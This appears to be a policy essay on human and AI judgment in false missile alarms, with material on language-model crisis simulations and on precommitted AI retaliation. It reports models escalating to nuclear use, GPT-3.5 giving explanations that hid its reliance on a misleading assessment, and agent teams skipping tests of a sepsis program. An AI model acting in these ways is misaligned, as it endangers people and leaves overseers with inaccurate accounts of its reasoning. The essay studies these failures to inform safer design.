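The *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing at about 12,000 feet, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Kahn and her co-authors treat the case as algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation, as Ding describes it, made the narrower finding that Aegis supplied accurate data. The crew still had to interpret that data. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on a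 scratch pad.

The computer may have caused some of the confusion. Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending, which was true of the jet, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Investigators put more weight on "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit it. Later studies attributed the confusion to too much information and awkward displays. The false report of a descent may not have changed the captain's decision. Admiral Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that it came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired, when he already had permission to fire.

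Captain Carlson of the nearby USS *Sides* saw the contact climbing on his own radar, detected none of a fighter's electronic emissions, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. But he did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave a better picture than his.

In the Patriot case, the crew had less reason to doubt the machine. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns in Iraq, writes that the Army had taught crews to trust the system without question and had trained them with rote drills. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The automatic mode made sense against heavy missile attacks, but the coalition soon controlled the air, as Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* points out. Friendly aircraft then made up more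 of the traffic, so any given alarm was more likely to be false.

After the Tornado's two crew members died, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile could fire. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The check failed because the order to prepare the launchers was in practice an order to fire. The Soviet preliminary command kept those two steps separate.

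Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops. Iran was expecting a counterattack. Its investigators said the missile unit's direction system was off by 105 degrees, and the Canadian team thought this likely. That error would have made an airliner leaving Tehran's airport seem to be approaching from Iraq. But experts told the team the error should not have affected how the operator saw the plane's speed or climb.

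By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target, the message did not get through, and he fired 20 seconds later. The rules required approval before firing, so he should not have fired without a reply. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's own timeline. The operator fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first. All 176 people on board the airliner died. Nine other airliners had left the same airport that night. The Government of Canada concluded that the unit's commanders had very likely missed several chances to notice the false bearing.

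Unlike Petrov, these crews could fire the weapons themselves and might die if they waited, since an attacker usually tries to destroy air defences first. A president who may lose the silo missiles faces some of the same pressure. The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shoot down and nobody counts the ones that crews correctly leave alone. The shootdowns therefore show that trained people sometimes confirm a false threat even when accurate contrary data are available, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

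### What makes doubt easier

Chatham House identified familiarity with the system's faults as among the things that had helped people judge well in the 1983 false alarm, the Norwegian rocket incident and Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. Petrov knew the software's weaknesses, and Blair thought nobody had conditioned Petrov to accept a computer's assessment as final. The Patriot crews had received nearly the opposite training. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's labels, though Hawley thought the courses were still too short. Technical knowledge may not be enough, however. The Canadian team had information suggesting that the man who fired on Flight 752 could have been an instructor on that type of missile system.

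Calm politics also helps people question an alarm. All three shootdowns happened during fighting or when a crew expected an attack, unlike the 1995 rocket alarm. But two Soviet decisions in September 1983 had different outcomes under the same tension. On 1 September, ground controllers confused a South Korean Boeing 747 with an American reconnaissance plane that had been flying nearby. A fighter pilot reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, but this worried no one on the ground, and he was ordered to fire. Less than four weeks later, Petrov reported his alarm as false. One difference is that the airliner had entered Soviet airspace, so the officers were right that something was there. A mistake about one aircraft also risked far less than a mistake about a nuclear attack, which may have made them less careful.

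Contrary evidence helps only if people can see it and understand it quickly, as American officers could with the direct sensor feeds in June 1980. On the *Vincennes*, seeing it required somebody to subtract altitude readings from one another during a battle. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

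This puts part of the responsibility on designers. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military puts a system into service. Ding makes a similar case about Aegis, whose developers rejected an engineer's plea for an indicator of changing altitude. The display that NORAD added after June 1980 is a partial counterexample, but it was a small change.

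People also need to be allowed to make mistakes. Chatham House recommends encouraging duty officers to think creatively about their systems and involving people with different kinds of expertise. Carlson had the expertise but deferred to a more advanced ship. Punishment can also discourage doubt, as Petrov's reprimand probably did. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for the opposite fault, failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

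### Dismissing a real attack

Doubt can also be a mistake. During Able Archer, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some of its nuclear forces. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, although standard procedure would have been to inform his superiors. Chatham House credits him with helping to defuse the crisis. But the American warning system had raised no alarm about the Soviet preparations, and Perroots did not know how extensive they were. He later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known. If the Soviet forces had been preparing to strike, his advice would have left the Americans less ready.

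The Patriot units went from trusting the machine too much to hardly trusting it at all. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before authorisation can be obtained, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop. Hawley adds that in a mass missile attack, operators who supervise the machine too closely could be overwhelmed.

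A general habit of suspicion is therefore a poor goal for training. The West Point cadets came closer to what training should aim for when they gave more weight to the adviser that had been tested more. Officers judging a nuclear warning would also have to adjust for how likely an attack is at the time, and no experiment described here measured whether people can do that in a few minutes.

### A check or a signature

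Breaking Defense, a defence news site, quotes an expert who says that a complacent person supervising a weapon provides only "the illusion of human judgment". Hawley makes a similar point about training, saying that an automated weapon with a poorly prepared crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In both descriptions, the result would be the same without the person, even if that person presses the button.

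A person's discretion is a real check on a machine when the person could plausibly reach a different answer and act on it. That requires evidence beyond the machine's conclusion, enough time to examine it, and a procedure in which nothing fires while the person is unsure. The officers of June 1980 had all three. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had about a minute to decide and had learned not to question the machine's label. The officer in the F/A-18 case did not understand what his order would do, so his review was closer to a formality.

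In a nuclear chain of command, duty officers know the sensors and their faults but do not decide whether to launch. An American president can refuse to launch for any reason, but in the few minutes available will mostly see evidence that others have already interpreted. A president could still refuse on grounds that need no sensor data, such as the political implausibility of an attack or a decision to wait for detonations. A president who relies entirely on the officers' assessment adds little independent check unless their doubts come with it. Those doubts may not reach the person deciding, just as Carlson's never reached the captain of the *Vincennes*.

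## Whether an AI system would have recognised the false alarms

AI could check a warning against other evidence before it reaches an officer, but it could also produce a false warning that officers find harder to doubt. Podvig (2023) raised this risk in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, after reconstructing the alarms almost minute by minute.

On 3 June, NORAD reported at 2.28 a.m. that no sensor had detected anything, and at 2.40 it assessed the information as false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference at 2.49. NORAD gave a formal "no" at 2.54, and the conference ended at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

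Hart and Goldwater thought the duty officer called the conference to close the incident, which Podvig finds "way too generous". He thinks the operators gave a lot of weight to random numbers even though the satellites and radars showed no attack. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment, he suggests, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because the staff there might not have known how the system reached its assessment. Podvig may be too hard on the operators, who took no irreversible step. But they could trust NORAD's denial because NORAD's own analysis did not pass through the faulty device. If one AI system had supplied every command post, including NORAD, the operators would have had no independent analysis to check it against.

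### Five alarms and three designs

How well software would have done depends on its design and the information it received. The simplest design, a fixed rule, might accept a warning only if satellites and radars both report at least 50 missiles. A classifier learns from labelled signals from past launches and exercises, then estimates how closely a new signal resembles an attack. A language-model agent can also read documents, query other systems and reason about politics. The entries below are inferences from how each alarm arose, not test results.

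| Alarm | Fixed rule | Classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rocket body, October 1979 | Rejects: one object, one radar | Probably rejects, with enough examples of debris | Probably rejects, with a list of objects leaving orbit |
| Test scenario, November 1979 | Rejects: silent sensors | May accept: resembles its training exercises | Probably rejects: silent sensors, a test under way |
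| Failed chip, June 1980 | Rejects: silent sensors | Misses the fault if it analyses only sensor data | Probably rejects: silent sensors, senseless numbers |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Rejects: too few missiles | May accept: resembles missile exhaust | Unclear: too few missiles, but a tense period |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Rejects: one missile | May accept: flies like a Trident | Probably rejects if it finds the notice |

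The fixed rule rejects all five alarms, but it would also reject a real submarine-launched missile aimed at Moscow. In a large attack from land, it would have to wait about half the flight time for the radars. The threshold of 50 was also chosen with hindsight. And the rule works only if it reads the sensors directly. If it had run on the computer used for the November 1979 test, it might have received the simulated attack as sensor data.

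That alarm could have been especially hard for a classifier to recognise as false. No country has come under nuclear missile attack, so the classifier's training examples of attacks would have to come from simulations. The false attack was also a simulation, written to look realistic, so a classifier trained this way could have been very confident that it was real.

In June 1980, the classifier's place in the network would have mattered more than its accuracy. A classifier in Colorado would have correctly found no attack, but the faulty chip would still have sent 2s to everyone else. A program at SAC that checked for odd messages might have flagged a missile count that jumped from 2 to 200 in eighteen seconds.

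The Soviet computer in 1983 already worked as a classifier, comparing bright objects with the known characteristics of a rocket flare. A modern classifier would have done better only if its training examples included sunlight reflected from high clouds near the equinox. Oko had entered service in late 1982, so the false alarm probably came in its first autumn on duty. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was also unfamiliar, but a classifier could have learned from that flight before the notified launch in 1999.

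Wider context would have helped most in 1995. An agent that could search government correspondence might have found Norway's letter, and the aviation warning would have been another clue. But somebody would have had to give it access, and the Russian government had failed to get the same information to its own radar crews. The agent would also have had to consider that an attacker could file a notice as cover.

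In 1983 an AI agent could have reasoned, as Petrov did, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. But it might also have read Soviet intelligence reports about American preparations for a surprise attack, which would have made the attack seem more plausible. Petrov distrusted the warning system because he had worked on its faults for years. An agent would have known about those faults only if somebody had recorded them and given it the file, and officially the warning system was ready for service.

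Giving these cases to a current language model would be a weak test, because Petrov's story is so common in training data that the model might recognise it instead of working out that the alarm was false.

### What AI could add to a warning system

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, makes the case for AI in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). American warning systems' processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. Long argues that AI could assess a possible attack faster by combining that data with records of earlier launches, and could quickly add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness or patrol patterns. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated process, but gives no figures.

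Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November 2026, reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Agahi also describes plans announced by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and look for readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

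Better analysis of speed and altitude might have identified the falling rocket body in October 1979 sooner. It would have helped less in 1995, when the object was a real rocket that flew much like a missile. American computers were already comparing infrared signatures in 1980, and a search for faulty sensors would have found none in June of that year because the sensors were working.

AI could also save time. On 3 June 1980, a program could have compared every display with the sensor data within seconds. In a real emergency, that speed could give the president more minutes to decide, unless commanders came to expect faster decisions because assessments were faster.

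Long's proposal to add intelligence about readiness is riskier. Forces go on alert in a crisis for many reasons, including fear of being attacked. A system that gave readiness too much weight could turn one false sensor reading into a confident warning. NORAD's reported practice of counting political intelligence as confirmation could have a similar effect. A well-calibrated system would avoid that mistake, but there have been too few nuclear crises to calibrate one on.

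The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI for nuclear tasks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reassessed their article from two years earlier on the opportunities and risks of AI in the nuclear chain of command. They judged that, as of June, nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The Defense Innovation Unit's plans, reported in September, suggest that interest in using AI for missile warning has since grown, but they would not put AI in charge of an assessment.

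### Missing data and planted data

The historical data that Long counts as an advantage come from launches that were not nuclear attacks. Engineers can simulate attacks, but a model trained on simulations learns their assumptions about how an enemy would behave. If the simulated attacks involve hundreds of missiles, the model may dismiss a small attack meant to kill the leadership. If they include many small attacks, it may mistake a false alarm like the one in 1983 for a real attack.

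A model can also assign high confidence to a misreading of an unfamiliar input, as the far simpler Soviet system did in 1983. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false positive could be devastating because it is hard to explain how neural networks reach their decisions. This opacity would make little difference in the first few minutes, since Petrov's crew could not explain their alarm in time either. It would matter more afterwards, when engineers had to find the fault and prove they had fixed it.

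At the February 2026 meeting for which Long wrote his essay, participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model's success at other tasks is therefore weak evidence that it can judge missile warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include special tests for nuclear uses, which would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and how well people and AI perform together.

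Agahi raises a different objection, that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat. This applies more to classifiers than to recent language models, which can take in a great deal of context. With those models, the harder problem is whether the context is complete and true. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to help identify targets. A conventional strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, and Agahi cites it as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

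An adversary could also supply false data, which worried Hart and Goldwater after June 1980. Podvig points out that this worry can itself distort judgment. Operators trained to expect sabotage may be slower to accept that a fault is accidental.

An attacker would usually gain more by hiding a real attack than by faking one, since a fake could provoke the retaliation the attacker fears. AI might make an attack easier to hide if the attacker knew what the system had learned to dismiss. A system trained on the Norwegian case, for example, might give too much weight to a notice of a research flight.

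### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most experiments on language models and nuclear weapons are games in which the models advise or play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an influential early study in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in a 14-day simulated crisis among eight countries, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five models, which are now long out of date, were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear use.

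In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum.

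Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence.

One of his scenarios resembles a missile warning. The instructions say that the opponent may launch a massive nuclear strike within hours, that intelligence agencies report this "with high confidence", and that failing to strike first means certain destruction. Two of the three all-out wars occurred in this scenario. But the instructions present the threat as a fact, and the player has no satellite or radar data to check it against. The game can therefore show what a model does when it is told an attack is coming, but not how likely it is to mistake a false alarm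 for a real attack.

Both players apparently received the same briefing. If so, each began with a false warning, because neither model had yet decided to attack. In one of these games, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. This single decision is the closest the published examples come to an override.

Payne's simulated accidents are not false alarms either. They make a player's real action more extreme than the player intended, and the opponent does not learn that it was an accident. An opponent who retaliates has misread the intention behind a real event, which was also the danger with the Norwegian rocket, whereas the June 1980 warning was of missiles that did not exist.

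Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. Poor advice from an AI about a warning is a more plausible danger than an unauthorised launch, but these games were not designed to measure it.

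Later studies found very different rates of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use combined ranged from 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Payne's figure is much higher partly because a long game gives both sides many chances to use a weapon and rewards winning, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time.

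They also asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An adviser whose recommendation changes when the question is repeated would be a poor check on a warning. Repeating the question could reveal that the model was unsure, though a model can also be consistently wrong. The available answers did not include asking for more information, which is what an officer with a doubtful warning most needs to do.

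Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the prompt could affect whether a model launched. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win at once. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in both languages. Here too, the models had no warning to assess.

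The strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026) includes an early-warning signal, but it appears only while a player can see an enemy missile silo. It did not appear in any of the 46 matches that ended in a nuclear launch. The losing models therefore received no warning of the attack, and how they would have responded to one is unknown.

### A test with a misleading warning

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises one experiment in which the warning did conflict with the evidence. The experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, tested 113 people and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each participant worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators, and decided whether to launch a pre-emptive strike. Some also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from a specialised AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger,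 but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| Participants | Launched without AI advice | Launched with advice that had been reliable so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 90% |

The models had the information they needed to reject the AI assessment, because they also received indicators that contradicted it. Without the assessment, neither model launched in that crisis. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches with the assessment, its explanation did not mention the assessment and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Anyone who relied on that explanation would have looked for the error in the indicators instead of the assessment.

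Each model answered only ten times per condition, so GPT-4's true rate with the advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Current models are far more capable and might do better. The choice was also whether to strike first, rather than how to respond to missiles already in flight. Still, the result suggests that a second AI system may repeat the first one's mistake if it is given the first one's conclusion. Tao recommends running different systems in parallel without showing any of them the others' output, and training them differently so that they are less likely to fail in the same way.

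A better experiment would give current models pairs of similar displays, one from a simulated attack and one from a fault, and change one clue at a time. The models could wait or request more data, and the researchers would count both missed attacks and false alarms accepted as real.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate would take about 8,000 serious warnings. At the American rate around 1980, people would need some 3,000 years to face that many, but a program could quickly work through the same number of simulated warnings. The result would hold only for the kinds of fault the testers had thought to simulate, and Oko's designers had apparently not thought of the alignment with the sun that occurred in 1983.

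## What is lost when an AI agent carries out a precommitted response

An AI agent whose operators have fixed its response in advance retaliates when the stated trigger occurs, even if it recognises that the alarm is false. Such an agent need not control nuclear weapons. One might guard a company's network and disable the servers of anyone who attacks it, while another might manage supply contracts and cancel every order if a partner breaks one. As with Schelling's steering wheel, the aim is to deter opponents by making it impossible to back down.

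### An attack and a report of an attack

The threat "if you attack, I will retaliate" refers to an attack, but an agent has only evidence of one, such as sensor readings, logs and messages from other programs. Its operators can therefore only program it to retaliate if the evidence meets certain conditions. This rule leads to the same action as the original threat when the evidence is accurate, but not when there is a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed an attack that wasn't happening, so a commitment to respond to the display would have required a launch even though a commitment to respond to an attack would not. Perimeter's explosion sensors reduce the risk of such an error but don't eliminate it.

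*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who cannot be sure who attacked, a common problem with cyberattacks. The defender can make three mistakes: perceiving an attack that did not happen, missing one that did, and blaming the wrong attacker. An agent committed to responding to every reported attack would retaliate against an innocent party after a false alarm or a misidentification.

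False alarms also weaken the threat of retaliation. Suppose an attack gains the attacker 10 and retaliation costs it 100. Attacking then leaves it worse off on average only if doing so raises the chance of retaliation by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that answers every real attack deters well if it rarely retaliates otherwise. If it also retaliates 95 per cent of the time when nothing has happened, holding back lowers the opponent's risk by only 5 points, which is too little to deter an attack.

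The model by Baliga and colleagues supports this reasoning. In it, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. Committing to a retaliatory strategy in advance also helps, but the best commitment is not always to retaliate more after every signal. Slides on the same work, published by the research company NSI in 2019, recommend retaliating aggressively when the culprit is clear and holding back when it is not. But in the model, pursuing too much certainty about the culprit can weaken deterrence, so a check can require too much proof.

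### What the human check supplied

In past false alarms, people used knowledge that the trigger conditions didn't include. Officers in 1960 knew that Khrushchev was in New York, and Petrov knew the weaknesses of his software. An AI agent with broad access to information might know more than any duty officer, but the commitment stops it from acting on that knowledge. Operators could list the kinds of contrary evidence that cancel a retaliation, though few would have thought to include a foreign leader's travel plans. If they let the agent ignore the trigger whenever it judges an alarm false, they restore the discretion that the commitment was meant to remove. A human officer under equally strict orders would also be unable to act on such knowledge, so this loss comes from the commitment rather than from using a machine.

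People also took time to respond, often without meaning to. In October 1962, a report of a missile heading for Tampa proved false when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion. An AI agent can retaliate before such evidence arrives. Delay is the easiest part of the human check to build into an agent, since it takes only a line of code, but operators will be tempted to leave it out if an attack could destroy their means of retaliating.

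Reluctance to launch, such as Petrov's stated wish not to be the cause of a third world war, is harder to copy because it might lead a person either to demand better evidence or to refuse to retaliate even after a real attack. Precommitment aims to remove only the refusal. In principle, an AI agent could improve on many people by demanding strong evidence and then retaliating without hesitation. It is unclear whether developers could train an agent to be cautious about evidence without also making it reluctant to retaliate, or convince an opponent that they had.

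Fear of blame can make an officer careful, but it also encouraged the Russian duty general in 1995 to report the alarm to his superiors. An agent can keep a far better log than Petrov did, and its operators can test it on thousands of cases before using it. But punishing an agent after a mistake achieves little unless its training has already made it careful. In practice, its owners and builders have to answer for its mistakes, even though they will usually not have seen the warning before it acted.

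Replacing people with AI agents can also reduce the variety of responses to an order. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s. Suppose each of thirty people independently has a one in thirty chance of obeying such an order. On average one obeys, and the chance that all of them do is negligible. Thirty identical copies of an AI model, given the same input, may all make the same choice. If they all obey one mistaken order in thirty and refuse the rest, the average is still one mistaken response per order, but all thirty responses come at once. Using differently trained models, as Tao recommends, would restore some variety, though models that have learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

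Adding more copies can even reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on this task. Its teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than its single agents' programs did. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the difference was about one point.

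Agents in the teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data or to try to fix a harm they had noticed. Across the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification.

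All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved retaliation. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a second agent will provide a second check. An agent assigned only to approve the format of a retaliation order might not check whether an attack had happened.

### One misreading in a thousand

Suppose two agents deal with each other 1,000 times. Each misreads the other as hostile once in 1,000 dealings on average, and retaliates whenever it does. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unprovoked retaliation is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86 per cent. A check that catches 95 per cent of misreadings reduces this chance to about 10 per cent.

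If each retaliation triggers one from the other agent, a single misreading is enough to make every later dealing hostile. The last column below gives the average number of hostile dealings out of 1,000, including the one in which the error occurs.

| Check on each agent | Chance of an unprovoked retaliation | Average number of hostile dealings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 568 |
| A copy that repeats half of the errors | 63% | 368 |
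| An independent check that catches 95% | 10% | 48 |
| Two independent checks that each catch 95% | 0.5% | 2.5 |

If the two checks in the bottom row were copies that missed the same errors, they would catch no more errors than one check. Software agents might also deal with each other a million times, and even the 95 per cent check would then let through about a hundred misreadings.

Checking the facts can prevent a chain of retaliation that starts with a false report, but it cannot end the chain once it has begun, because the attacks that follow are real and even a perfectly accurate check would confirm them. To stop at that point, an agent has to find out why the other one attacked, or let some attacks go unanswered.

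If each retaliation provokes another with probability *r*, one misreading leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) retaliations, which is two if *r* is 50 per cent and ten if it is 90 per cent. If the retaliations escalate, each doing twice as much harm as the one before, the expected total harm has no limit once *r* reaches 50 per cent.

Experiments with people also favour leniency. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Chance sometimes changed a player's chosen move. When the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible, the successful strategies did not retaliate for the first offence. Gevers points out in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* that "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, does well in the ordinary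 game but badly when chance can change moves in this way.

In Rand, Fudenberg and colleagues' *It's the Thought That Counts*, players could see what their opponent had intended. They cooperated about as much as people do in games without noise, and most responded only to the intention. AI agents that could show each other reliable records of their decisions might do the same. But the players in these experiments could take a loss and wait to see what happened next. Leniency is much riskier if the first real attack could destroy the ability to respond.

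### Racing to commit

Competition could push agents to commit to threats before anyone has thought about errors or leniency. *The Commitment Races problem*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), describes this danger for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and do not care who started a dispute. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and it threatens others who are likely to give in. The agent that commits first therefore gains an advantage. Committing first here means that the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own choice, whichever agent committed earlier in time.

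Each agent then has a reason to commit early, although both would benefit from learning more beforehand. In Kokotajlo's example, two highly capable AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains. The other uses a different formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. Both systems have an accurate report of what the other demanded, and no sensor has failed. They go to war because they define bullying differently and neither can change its definition.

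Kokotajlo argues that even an agent clever enough to be dangerous may not foresee this problem, because the pressure to commit comes early, when the agent may still be less wise than it will become. He adds that AI systems could make extreme commitments more easily than people, by altering their code. One example is the "grim trigger", a policy of never cooperating again after a single offence. In the table above, that policy would turn one misreading into permanent hostility. His argument is theoretical, and he is not certain the problem is big.

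Confident solutions to commitment races have been hard to defend. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* now opens with a note from its author reporting a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

Conflict between AI systems is one of the main research subjects of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. The preface to its agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, counts strategic threats by powerful AI agents among the largest potential sources of suffering. The Center cites the Cold War as a prime example of the danger strategic threats have posed.

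In the group's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni gives a simpler example of a race. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before finding out that the other has too. Here the information is out of date rather than false, but the commitment has the same effect because neither system can respond to what it learns afterwards.

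### Making a clash less costly

Negotiators usually avoid a clash by agreeing on a fair division, but the two systems in Kokotajlo's example could not agree on what was fair. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement, a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have behaved under the old rules. The parties therefore do not have to agree on who would have won.

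*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of chicken in which both drivers commit to a replacement game before playing.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one who dares, 3 for the other |
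| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every new payoff is half of the old one plus 2.5, so the same choices remain attractive and the drivers should play as they would have anyway. Nobody does worse, and most outcomes are better. The winner's payoff stays at 5 because the original game also includes a move that gives one player 8 and the other nothing, and the winner has promised to give 3 of that 8 to the other player. When both dare, a lottery replaces the certain crash. On these payoffs, the lottery has to produce a real crash five times in twelve, so the threat still has some force.

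Safe improvements are not always possible. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players pay each other, give up some of their own winnings, or sell an outside party a contract that depends on the result. They found that in randomly generated games, these options, especially payments between players, made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

The research agenda describes two applications for agents that threaten each other. In a "simulated conflict", both sides bargain as hard as before, but if bargaining fails they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A "surrogate goal" gives an agent something new to care about, so that opponents threaten that instead of what its owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in 2016.

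Each side must also want to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study agents that can read each other's programs. The agents' programs bargain as usual, but "renegotiate" if the result would be a damaging clash. According to a summary of the work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, if all agents used such programs, each would do at least as well as under the peaceful deal it liked least. The summary lists great-power conflict and "AI flash wars" among the failures this could prevent.

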